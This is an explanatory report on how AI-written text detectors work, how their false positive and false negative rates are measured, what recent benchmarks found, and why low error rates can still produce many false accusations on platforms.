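# Why AI-written text is hard to detect reliably, and what platforms can do instead

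## What does an AI-text detector do, and how are its errors measured?

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a large language model (LLM), rather than a person, wrote a piece of text, based on the text alone. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Teachers, publishers, recruiters and social platforms use detectors.

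Many researchers and platforms hold that no detector can identify AI-written text reliably, because it will flag some human writing as AI-written and miss AI text from anyone who takes care to avoid detection. Detector companies, however, report very low error rates. Pangram Labs put the rate for its July 2026 version at one false alarm in 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24000 documents*. To judge a figure like that, readers need to know what the detector's score measures and which errors the figure leaves out.

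### How an LLM produces text

An LLM generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes how each token is chosen. The model takes the user's prompt and computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. This process leaves no deliberate trace unless the model's operator adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the operator can later test for with a key.

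Developers first train a model only to continue text, which produces a base model. They then train most models further to follow requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the usual kind behind a chatbot. A model trained on Shakespeare will sound like Shakespeare, as the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out in *AI detection tools cannot prove that text is AI-generated*, so models don't all have to share one voice. He says detectors work anyway because instruction tuning pushes all the strong chatbots towards a similar tone, and nearly everyone who wants an essay written for them will use one of those chatbots.

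### Three kinds of detector

The oldest kind runs a statistical test of how predictable a text is to a model. The basic quantity is perplexity. To compute it, one feeds the text to an LLM, notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token L)]

Here L is the number of tokens, and each token's probability is calculated given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. LLM text tends to have lower perplexity than human prose because a similar model generated it by favoring probable tokens.

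Using perplexity alone can produce both false positives and false negatives. Emi and Spero (2024) note in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that a perplexity test marks famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence as machine-written, because they are in the models' training data and their wording is therefore highly predictable. Unusual prompts can cause false negatives. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words were natural given the prompt, but a detector does not have the prompt, and without it the passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text.

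Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second model. At each position in the text, both models produce a full set of next-token probabilities, and the cross-perplexity measures how improbable one model's predictions are, on average, under the other. A strange topic raises both perplexity and cross-perplexity, so Binoculars divides the logarithm of the perplexity by the logarithm of the cross-perplexity. This ratio roughly measures how surprising the writer's choices were compared with those a machine would have made in the same place. Binoculars treats any text with a ratio below 0.901 as machine-written, so it correctly classified the capybara passage, which had a ratio of 0.73.

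Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed in *DetectGPT* that text sampled from a model sits near a local peak of that model's probability, so almost any small rewording makes it less probable, while rewording a human sentence may raise or lower its probability. To test a passage, they had a second model replace short spans covering about 15% of the words, repeated this 100 times, and compared the original's log-probability with the average for the altered copies. A large drop suggests that the model wrote the passage. The method works best with probabilities from the suspected model itself, which were not available for ChatGPT.

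Classifiers trained on labelled examples need no theory of why machine text differs from human text. Developers collect texts of known origin and train a neural network to tell them apart, but the network may learn an accidental difference, such as topic or formatting. Emi and Spero built Pangram from a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, and had LLMs write a "mirror" of selected ones. For example, a prompt might ask for a title for a human essay, then for a new essay with that title. They ran the partly trained classifier over the human pool, generated mirrors of the texts it wrongly flagged as AI-written, and trained it again on these hard cases.

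GPTZero, another commercial classifier, sorts documents into human, AI and mixed. The mixed class is useful because, as Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPTZero*, a score of 50% with only two classes could mean either that half the document is certainly AI-written or that the whole document has an even chance of being AI-written. All trained classifiers are weak on material unlike their training data, where they can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

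The third kind of detector is a general-purpose LLM. The user asks it whether a human or a machine wrote the text. This used to be close to useless. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 15 LLMs wrote 1,000 short texts each, and each model then judged all of them along with 1,000 human texts. Models from 2023 and early 2024 were right only 52% of the time, mostly because they called nearly everything human. Those from 2024–25 were right 60.5% of the time, and called more than a third of the human texts machine-written. The 2026 models reached 93.7%. Models were not consistently better at recognising their own output, which fits the fact that a chatbot keeps no record of what it has written. The reasons models gave deserve less trust than their verdicts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 cited the detail and coherence of a passage on medical malpractice as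 signs of a human author, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the same qualities as the uniform tone of a machine.

All three kinds of detector examine only the finished text, without access to the typing, the drafts or the chat window. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that a Binoculars score predicts how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced the text. If one student composes a paragraph and another pastes an identical one from a chatbot, the two get the same score. Some texts hold no information about their origin, such as OpenAI's example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever compiles it.

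### Counting the errors

To turn a detector's scores into decisions, someone has to set a threshold and treat texts that score above it as AI-written. (Binoculars gives machine text low scores, so texts below its threshold are treated as AI-written.) In the invented example below, a detector gives each of 200 texts a score from 0 to 1. People wrote 100 of the texts, and an LLM wrote the other 100.

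| Threshold | Human texts flagged (of 100) | AI texts flagged (of 100) | False positive rate | True positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 95 | 10% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 85 | 3% | 85% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 60 | 1% | 60% | 40% |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags. The true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. All three rows use the same detector and the same texts. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 wrongly flags nine fewer human-written texts but misses 35 more AI-written ones. An advertised "99% accurate" is therefore hard to interpret without both error rates. The even split between human and AI texts is also rare in real collections.

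Researchers commonly get around the problem in two ways. The first is to set every detector to the same false positive rate and compare how much AI text each one catches. Adam and colleagues use 1% for the open-source detectors they test. Hans and colleagues use 0.01% because, they argue, false accusations do the most harm. The second is to report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 200 texts form 10,000 pairs of one AI text and one human text. If a pair counts as half right when both scores fall between the same two thresholds, the invented detector ranks about 9,580 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of about 0.96.

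Comparing AUROC scores is one way to check Goedecke's suggestion about instruction tuning. *SPADE* (2026), which presents a trained detector, compares instruction-tuned and base versions of three model families. The detector's average AUROC was 0.944 on text from the instruction-tuned models and 0.776 on text from the base models. This large drop suggests that the detector relies heavily on chatbot style.

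AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks texts, so a high score does not guarantee a usable tool. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), two detectors that the researchers trained on Kazakh text reached an AUROC of 0.998, but their default thresholds were badly placed. A public detector built for English flagged 81.4% of the human-written Kazakh passages, and its AUROC of 0.292 means that it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than AI text. Hans and colleagues add that AUROC often has little to do with how much AI text a detector catches when the false positive rate must stay below 1%, as most institutions would want.

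Users of commercial detectors also move the threshold, often without noticing, when they decide which labels count as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) includes a check on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, where any flag can be presumed wrong. GPTZero's false positive rate was very low for its "AI" label, but rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts were also counted and lower confidence was accepted. But counting "mixed" as a detection also reduced false negatives when the research group Epoch AI tested detectors on AI passages written in imitation of particular authors. Pangram's false negative rate fell from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

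### Where the belief in infeasibility came from

Much of the pessimism about detectors stems from a free classifier that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in January 2023. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that, on a deliberately hard set of English texts, the tool labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones as likely AI-written. On the 200 texts above, that would mean 74 misses and nine false accusations. OpenAI had already adjusted the threshold to hold false positives down, and moving it again would have reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. The company withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

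Within weeks, OpenAI followed with guidance for teachers. It answered the question of whether AI detectors work with "In short, no" and added that no tool, including its own, had proven reliable, as ProPakistani reported in *AI Checking Tools Don't Actually Work, Not Even ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI has since narrowed that answer. On its current help page, *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, it answers "In short, not in our experience" and declines to comment on other developers' tools, but later on the page it still says that detectors cannot accurately identify AI text.

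The 26% and 9% figures describe one early classifier and are now mainly of historical interest. By October 2025, error rates varied so widely between tools that a general verdict on detectors would reveal little about any one of them. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, put Pangram's error rates near zero, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

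### Four claims that people run together

"Detection doesn't work" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Saying that AI-written text is hard to detect reliably can mean that detectors err too often. Whether measured error rates support that claim depends on the detector, the threshold, the kind of text and the year. OpenAI's figures supported it for its own tool. What error rate is too high also depends on how many of the texts under review are AI-written and on what happens to the people whose work the detector flags.

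Another criticism of detectors is that they are easy to evade. This concerns only false negatives, and only those from writers who try to avoid detection, so even a detector that never flags human writing could have this problem. The statistician Ambuj Tewari (2025) explains in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way...* that a detector must be publicly available to be useful, but that this availability also helps people evade it. Writers can keep revising until the score drops, or pay for a humanizer, a tool sold to rewrite AI text so that detectors judge it human.

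The claim that detection is impossible in principle is mathematical. Ghosal and colleagues describe a 2023 theorem under which even the best possible detector approaches guessing as the distribution of AI text approaches that of human text. They also describe the reply that enough text will separate the two distributions unless they are identical. Neither result gives the error rate of any actual detector, and how closely the output of today's models matches human text has to be measured.

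Finally, Goedecke argues that a score cannot prove a case against one person, even while calling the tools "both impressive and useful". *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) likewise accepts that a detector may classify texts very accurately, but objects to treating its output as a record of where a text came from regardless of context. An error rate describes a detector's behaviour over thousands of documents, but a disciplinary panel has to decide how one document was written. Pangram Labs concedes part of this in its *Model Card for Pangram 3.3*, which acknowledges that the error rate is not zero and that a false accusation can cause reputational damage and emotional trauma. Goedecke knows students who now record their keystrokes or photograph their drafts so that they have some evidence of their writing process if a detector flags their work.

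## How accurate are the best detectors on unedited text?

The best detectors nearly always catch English prose that a chatbot wrote, if it is a few hundred words long and posted unchanged. They also rarely flag human-written prose of that length. Three tests published between August 2025 and December 2026 support this, but they are not fully independent, because the latest reuses texts from the other two. All three also leave out much of what people post online.

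### Four detectors and six kinds of writing

Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago ran the test that produced the near-zero error rates in the BFI brief. They took 1,992 human-written passages from public datasets: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. All the passages predate 2020, so no chatbot could have written them. For every passage, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write another on the same topic and of about the same length.

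Jabarian and Imas ran all of this text through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and one open-source detector, RoBERTa, which OpenAI had trained on the output of the much older GPT-2. The table gives the commercial detectors' error rates. "Flagged" is the false positive rate and "missed" is the false negative rate, from the easiest of the four models to detect to the hardest.

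| Genre (average words) | Pangram flagged | Pangram missed | GPTZero flagged | GPTZero missed | Originality.ai flagged | Originality.ai missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels (967) | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0–3.2% | 0.3% | 0–0.6% |
| Résumés (790) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| News (460) | 0.1% | 0–0.3% | 1.0% | 0–1.7% | 0.3% | 0–1.0% |
| Blogs (199) | 0% | 0–1.0% | 0.5% | 0–4.5% | 0% | 0–2.1% |
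| Restaurant reviews (133) | 0.8% | 0–2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0–7.0% | 2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| Amazon reviews (80) | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 2.4% | 0.5–5.0% | 1.7% | 0–1.6% |

These rates are far below those of OpenAI's withdrawn classifier, though OpenAI had tested it on deliberately hard texts. Some of the rates also rest on very few texts. Pangram's 0.5% on Amazon reviews, for example, is one review in 200. Errors were more common in the two kinds of review, where the detectors had less text to work with. RoBERTa, the free tool, flagged more than 30% of the human passages in every genre, so a user who tried only that tool would have concluded that detection was hopeless.

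### Thresholds and policy caps

The rates in the table depend on thresholds that no ordinary user could have chosen. For each detector and each genre, Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold that gave the largest value of a quantity called Youden's J:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

They calculated J on the same texts they used to measure errors, which gave every detector its best possible result. The chosen thresholds varied widely. For Pangram, a restaurant review counted as AI-written if it scored above about 0.002, while an excerpt from a novel had to score 1.0.

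Youden's J also gives equal weight to false accusations and missed AI texts. In the invented example of 200 texts, J is 0.85 at a threshold of 0.50, 0.82 at 0.80 and 0.59 at 0.95. Maximizing J would therefore mean using 0.50 and wrongly flagging ten of the 100 human texts, an error rate few schools would accept.

The paper also gives results with the threshold fixed at 0.5 for every genre. Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 2.9% of the AI ones, so the strong results for these two detectors don't depend on tuning the threshold. Originality.ai did much worse than in the table and missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. Its low error rates in the table depended on tuned thresholds, such as about 0.003 for novels.

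Jabarian and Imas propose a different approach, which they call a policy cap. Before choosing a detector, the institution weighs the harm of false positives and decides what rate it can tolerate. It then finds the threshold that keeps each detector within that rate, as Hans and colleagues did at 0.01%. The detectors can then be compared, even though a score of 0.8 may mean something different on each. The next table shows the share of AI text missed under three caps, again from the easiest model to the hardest.

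| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% | over 99% |
| 0.01% | 1.0–2.1% | 7.5–51.3% | 100% | 100% |

GPTZero is very good in the first row and useless in the second because its scores cluster at the extremes. Its false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The 14 or so human passages it wrongly flagged seem to have scored as high as the AI passages, so the only way to exclude them was to flag nothing.

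The bottom row needs some caution because 1,992 passages are too few to test a cap of 0.01%. A single error among them is a rate of 0.05%, which was the measured false positive rate for Pangram and Originality.ai at the thresholds chosen under that cap. A platform that wanted to enforce such a strict cap would need tens of thousands of texts that it knew humans had written. Those texts would also have to resemble its own users' posts, because a threshold that works on novels and résumés may not work on forum comments.

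### How far the choice of texts helped the detectors

Old human text is useful for testing detectors because nobody disputes who wrote it, but it may also be easier to recognise as human. Novels make up half of Jabarian and Imas's human corpus, and a few of the old ones have no full stops. Because of this, a standard readability formula, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, gave the human novel excerpts an average of 45 years, against 8 to 10 for the AI versions. Even a simple detector could tell such passages apart. Pangram may also have trained on some of these public texts, since its training data includes a large pool of older human documents.

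People who read chatbot prose every day may have started to write a little like it. If so, detectors would have a higher false positive rate on text written now than on text from before 2020, and tests on the older text cannot show whether this has happened.

Epoch AI avoided the problem of tuned thresholds by using each detector's own verdict at its default setting. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, and 16 of those were fiction. Epoch AI then collected 297 passages from three 2026 models by giving them plain requests, such as asking for a short story about a lost dog. Pangram missed none of these, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

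The prompt made a large difference, however. To get imitations of particular authors, the researchers showed the same models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in that style. Pangram and GPTZero missed about a tenth of these imitations, and Originality.ai missed 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest genre, where each detector missed about a quarter of the imitations or slightly more. Pangram missed almost half of the scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These texts were also unedited, so the very low miss rates apply only to unedited text from ordinary prompts.

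### General-purpose models as detectors

The largest of the three tests, reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), compares trained detectors with ordinary LLMs. The researchers pooled 24 public datasets of student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews, academic papers and web text. They gave each LLM one document at a time, with no web access and no examples, and asked it to list its observations and then estimate what share of the prose was AI-written. They counted an estimate of 0.5 or more as a verdict of AI.

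Ten LLMs judged the full collection. The researchers then removed documents with unclear labels and any that at least one model failed to judge, which left 36,427. People had written 11,689 of these without AI, and LLMs had written 16,149 from start to finish. Nearly all the rest combined human ideas with AI prose, including human drafts that an LLM had polished, sometimes very lightly. The researchers did not score Pangram on these mixed texts because its developers define AI-edited text differently.

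Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught about 97% of the fully AI-written texts. To measure false positives, Desai and colleagues used 9,687 English documents they trusted to be human-written. Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one. Claude Opus 5.5 caught slightly more of the AI text, 98.6%, but flagged about ten of the human documents (0.1%). The researchers caution that these errors are too rare to rank the detectors firmly, and a count of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero.

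This is the best published evidence that detection works, but several features of the study make detectors look more accurate than they would be in use. One of its 12 authors, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram Labs and co-wrote Pangram's technical report. The 24 datasets include texts from Jabarian and Imas and from Epoch AI, so the study partly repeats their tests with newer detectors.

The exclusions matter more. Desai and colleagues left 2,002 human documents out of the false positive count. These included all non-English documents, where they suspected machine translation, and unclean web data, such as old pages with an AI-written summary added later. Across all 11,689 human documents, Carbon was right 99.7% of the time, which means roughly 35 false flags instead of one. Nearly all of those must have come from the excluded documents, of which Carbon flagged between 1% and 2%. The exclusions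 are defensible, since a machine-translated page isn't clearly human writing and some of the flags may have been correct. But a platform's moderators don't know which documents are unclean, so they can't remove them first.

Since the datasets are public, the LLMs may have seen some of the texts in training, labels included. The researchers checked this in a few ways:

- They tested 200 stories that were newer than the detectors' training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the rest of the fiction.
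- They changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, in case the models were simply reasoning that a text from 2015 must be human. This altered at most four of the 190 verdicts on prose from Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol or Carbon, no more than repeating the same prompt did.
- They ran the LLMs on 1,000 news articles published after all of the models had come out. The verdicts agreed with Pangram's 93% to 98% of the time.

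The results on news articles are the least reassuring. The LLMs flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram labelled human. Carbon had the lowest rate, 0.5% of 812 articles, but that is about 50 times its rate on the older documents. Either Carbon makes more mistakes on current prose, or some of the articles were AI-written and Pangram missed them. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't measure Pangram's accuracy on new text, because it treats Pangram's labels as correct.

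A separate evaluation used private writing samples, which reduces the worry about training data. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published it in September 2026 under the title *Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?* According to Desai and colleagues, it shows that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are competitive with commercial detectors.

LLMs have quickly become better at detecting AI-written text. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents. Average accuracy on prose, including lightly polished text, rose from 55% for GPT-4o (2024) to 75% for GPT-5.2 (late 2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83%. Cheaper models can still be a poor choice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, wrongly flagged about 2% of the documents trusted to be human-written.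 Yuan and colleagues had found a similar rise in accuracy using only short texts by LLMs and people, so the two studies support each other across different material.

The explanations LLMs give for their judgments have improved too. Different LLMs now mostly cite the same evidence for a given text, and the cues match those that earlier research identified, such as hedged assertions in AI prose. Their explanations differ more on which piece of evidence was decisive. A moderator could use the explanation as a guide to what to look at.

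### Expert readers

People can also learn to detect AI text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, who also co-wrote the Desai study, reported in 2025 that people who often use ChatGPT for writing tasks detect AI text accurately. Tewari, who is otherwise pessimistic about detection, accepts that heavy users of AI tools can spot AI text and that a panel of them can outperform automated tools.

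This finding matters for the argument about infeasibility because it means ordinary chatbot prose has features that an attentive reader can see without software. Using human readers is expensive for a platform, and Jabarian and Imas dismiss it as unable to keep up with the volume of writing that may need screening. A platform could still use experienced readers for a few disputed cases.

### Why older tests gave a bleaker picture

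Much of the research behind the view that detectors fail is now dated. *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, published in 2023 by Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues, is a broad comparison of detectors. Jabarian and Imas consider such independent studies out of date because the tools they covered used antiquated techniques.

*A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, a later paper by Tufts, Zhao and Li, tested seven detectors from the research literature, including Binoculars, on subjects, datasets and models that were new to them. The detectors performed poorly when the researchers held the false positive rate at a set level. This is a fair test of whether a detector generalises, but it didn't include Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai, so the result is consistent with RoBERTa's failure in Chicago and doesn't contradict the commercial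 detectors' success there.

The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* reports that the computer scientist Patrick Traynor and colleagues examined tools for finding AI text in scientific papers and judged them "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". Epoch AI's style imitations also escaped detection most often in scientific writing. But when Epoch AI used plain prompts, Pangram caught all 99 scientific passages and GPTZero caught 98, so the genre alone did not defeat those two detectors. Results depend heavily on which tool is tested and how the model is prompted.

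### What the benchmarks leave untested

For a social platform, the most obvious gap in this evidence is very short posts. Epoch AI's passages were about 500 words long, and the documents in the Desai study averaged 751. Jabarian and Imas separately tested passages under 50 words, about 160 by humans and 160 from each model. Pangram flagged 1.9% of the human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the human restaurant reviews as AI, and none of the human blog posts or news items. Outside news, it missed at most 6.7% of the AI texts from any model, while GPTZero missed up to 20%. Pangram's worst result was a 22% miss rate on news items by Claude Opus 4. That probably means it missed two texts out of nine, because all the rates for short news items are multiples of one ninth. Jabarian and Imas dropped Originality.ai from this test because it rejected some of the passages as too short.

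Even these figures may overstate the detectors' accuracy. One of the short AI texts printed in the paper is Claude Sonnet 4's polite refusal to make jokes about people with dwarfism, which most readers would recognise at once as a chatbot's. A ten-word forum reply gives a detector far less text to analyse, and none of the three studies reports error rates for posts that short.

The headline false positive rates also apply only to English. Desai and colleagues had other languages in their collection but excluded them from that count. A detector built for English failed on Kazakh, which shows how badly a tool can transfer to another language.

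Detectors and models both change with little notice, so every figure here applies only to the versions tested. Jabarian and Imas used AI texts written by models from 2025 or earlier, and they expected their results to go out of date. They recommend routine public audits, similar to bank stress tests, so that platforms can reset their thresholds before abuse becomes widespread.

Most of the AI text in these tests came from people who were not trying to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas tried one humanizer, StealthGPT, on their AI passages. Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any genre. GPTZero had missed at most 7% of the original passages in any genre, but it missed between 26% and 77% of the rewritten ones.

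## Why can a low error rate still mean too many false accusations?

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. A moderator handling a flagged post needs to know how likely the flag is to be correct. That depends on the detector's precision, the share of flagged texts that are AI-written. Precision depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all texts checked that are AI-written. The base rate varies between platforms, so no detector company can advertise a precision that will hold everywhere.

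### From error rate to precision

Suppose a platform gets 100,000 posts a day, 5% of them AI-written, and uses a detector that catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. Each day, the detector would flag 4,750 of the 5,000 AI posts and 950 of the 95,000 human posts, so about 17% of its flags would be wrong.

If only 0.5% of the posts are AI-written, the same detector flags 475 of the 500 AI posts and 995 of the 99,500 human ones. Its precision drops to 32%, even though its error rates haven't changed. A moderator who removed every flagged post would remove about two human posts for each AI one.

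Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. With b for the base rate:

precision = (b × true positive rate) / (b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

| AI share of posts | False positive rate | Correct flags a day | Wrong flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 475 | 995 | 32% |
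| 5% | 0.01% | 4,750 | about 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 475 | about 10 | 98% |

When AI text is rare, cutting false positives helps far more than catching extra AI posts. In the second row, a detector that caught every AI post would have a precision of only 33%. Even with a false positive rate of 0.01%, the platform would make about ten false accusations a day, or some 3,600 a year.

The same rule is simpler to use in the form of odds:

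odds after a flag = odds before it × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

If a detector catches 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 95. When 5% of texts are AI-written, a flag raises those odds from 1:19 to 5:1. When only 0.5% are, it raises them from 1:199 to about 1:2, so about two in three flagged texts were written by people.

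Even careful users of detectors mistake the false positive rate for the chance that a flag is wrong. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint, who moderates a romance book community, takes a false positive rate of one in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a one in 10,000 chance of being human-written. The last row of the table uses the same error rate, yet about one flag in 50 is wrong.

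### What zero errors can show

Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English documents that Desai and colleagues trusted to be human-written. If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if the true rate were above 3/n, a test of n texts would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

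For 9,687 documents, 3/n is 0.03%, or about one in 3,200. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate that would produce about 29 wrong flags a day on the platform above. A test would need 30,000 texts with no wrong flags to support a rate of 0.01%, and 72,000 to support the rate of one in 24,000 that Pangram Labs advertises.

The rule also assumes that the sample resembles the texts the detector will be used on. Many people suspect that Pangram does well on old writing because it was trained on it. To test this, veryfineprint bought and scanned 45 old books that had never had a digital edition. Pangram divided the 2.9 million words into 8,029 segments and flagged four. All four contained material that the AI scanning software had invented, including a table in Chinese on a blank page. Pangram therefore wrongly flagged none of the human prose, and the rule of three gives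 an upper limit of 0.04% for its false positive rate.

This is good evidence against simple memorisation, but the limit is too low. Segments of one book share an author and a style, so they aren't independent. If a detector tends to get a whole book right or wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 45 books than to 8,029 segments, and the limit rises to nearly 7%.

In its largest published test, Pangram Labs found no false positives among 25,996 student essays from the PERSUADE 2.0 collection, which gives an upper limit of 0.012% on the false positive rate. The computational linguist Emily Bender finds the perfect score suspicious. In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), she writes that perfect results in her field usually mean something is wrong with the test, such as test data that leaked into the training data. The scanned books make leakage a less likely explanation for Pangram's low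 error rates in general, but they don't rule it out for these essays.

Bender also objects that each of Pangram's case studies reports only one kind of error. A program that called every text human would have no false positives either. Pangram 4 doesn't do that, since in another case study she reproduces, it labelled 998 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash as fully AI-written. But her objection still holds, because the two studies use different kinds of text. A school would want to know how many AI-written student essays Pangram catches at the setting where it flags none of the human-written ones.

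### Why errors fall on some writers more than others

An average false positive rate of 0.01% could mean that every post has the same tiny risk of being wrongly flagged. It could also mean that one user in 1,000 writes in a way that gets one in ten of their posts wrongly flagged, while nobody else is ever affected. In the second case, a few people are accused repeatedly, and a moderator may take each new flag as confirmation of the last, even though the detector is making the same mistake about the same writing style.

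The best-known evidence of uneven errors is a 2023 Stanford study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The likely reason is that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, which gives their text low perplexity.

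That result no longer applies to the best detector. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) points out that the study predates Pangram, and that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English. Pangram Labs says it had no false positives on the student essays in any subgroup, including English learners, students with disabilities and each ethnic group. But each subgroup has fewer essays than the full collection, so the absence of false positives is weaker evidence of a low rate. If a group contributed 1,000 essays, the rule of three would allow a false positive rate of up to 0.3% for that group, 25 times the limit for the full collection. These findings also don't show that other detectors are reliable, such as the English tool that failed on Kazakh.

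Errors can also cluster by the kind of text, as Originality.ai's did on fiction in Epoch AI's test. The problem that makes perplexity tests flag the Declaration of Independence can also affect living authors. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that in late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested a passage from her own 2019 book, and a detector rated it machine-generated with 98.7% confidence. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says that even an unpublished draft can trigger a flag through its style, such as often grouping ideas in threes. Detectors weigh patterns across the whole piece, so one dash or one "delve" shouldn't be enough to trigger a flag.

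Bias can also enter through the choice of whose work to check. If readers mostly check the work of Black authors, Black authors will receive most of the false accusations, even if the detector has the same error rates for everyone. Comparing the detector's error rates across groups can't reveal this bias.

### What an average says about one text

Bender argues more broadly, as Goedecke does, that a detector's average accuracy cannot settle whether its output on a particular text is right. She especially criticizes a Pangram Labs article headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction" because it supports the headline only with Pangram's own scores. This assumes the scores are correct in the cases where the authors dispute them.

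The strength of her argument depends on how well anyone knows the error rate for similar texts. Suppose that one in 20 stories entered for a prize is AI-written, and that the detector catches 95% of them. If the false positive rate is one in 24,000, a flag raises the odds that a story is AI-written to 1,200 to 1. If the rate is 1% for that kind of story, a flag with the same score raises the odds to only 5 to 1. A low average rate over novels, news and school essays is a reason to expect a low rate for new literary fiction too, but nobody can calculate the exact odds for a single story from that average.

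In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) describes how a reader accused him of using AI in a year-old essay. The reader pointed to a section of about 300 words, which Pangram rated 100% AI-written with high confidence. deBoer, who says no LLM writes or edits anything he publishes, then bought a licence and submitted the entire essay of about 5,000 words. Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he broke that section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated some of them 100% human.

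The percentage is Pangram's estimate of how much of a text is AI-written, and a separate label gives its confidence. DeBoer notes that many people read "100% AI" as "100% certain". Even when the percentage is read correctly, the contradiction remains, because a fully human essay cannot contain a fully AI-written section. He also reports that he could often change the verdict on a passage by surrounding human writing with AI text, or the reverse.

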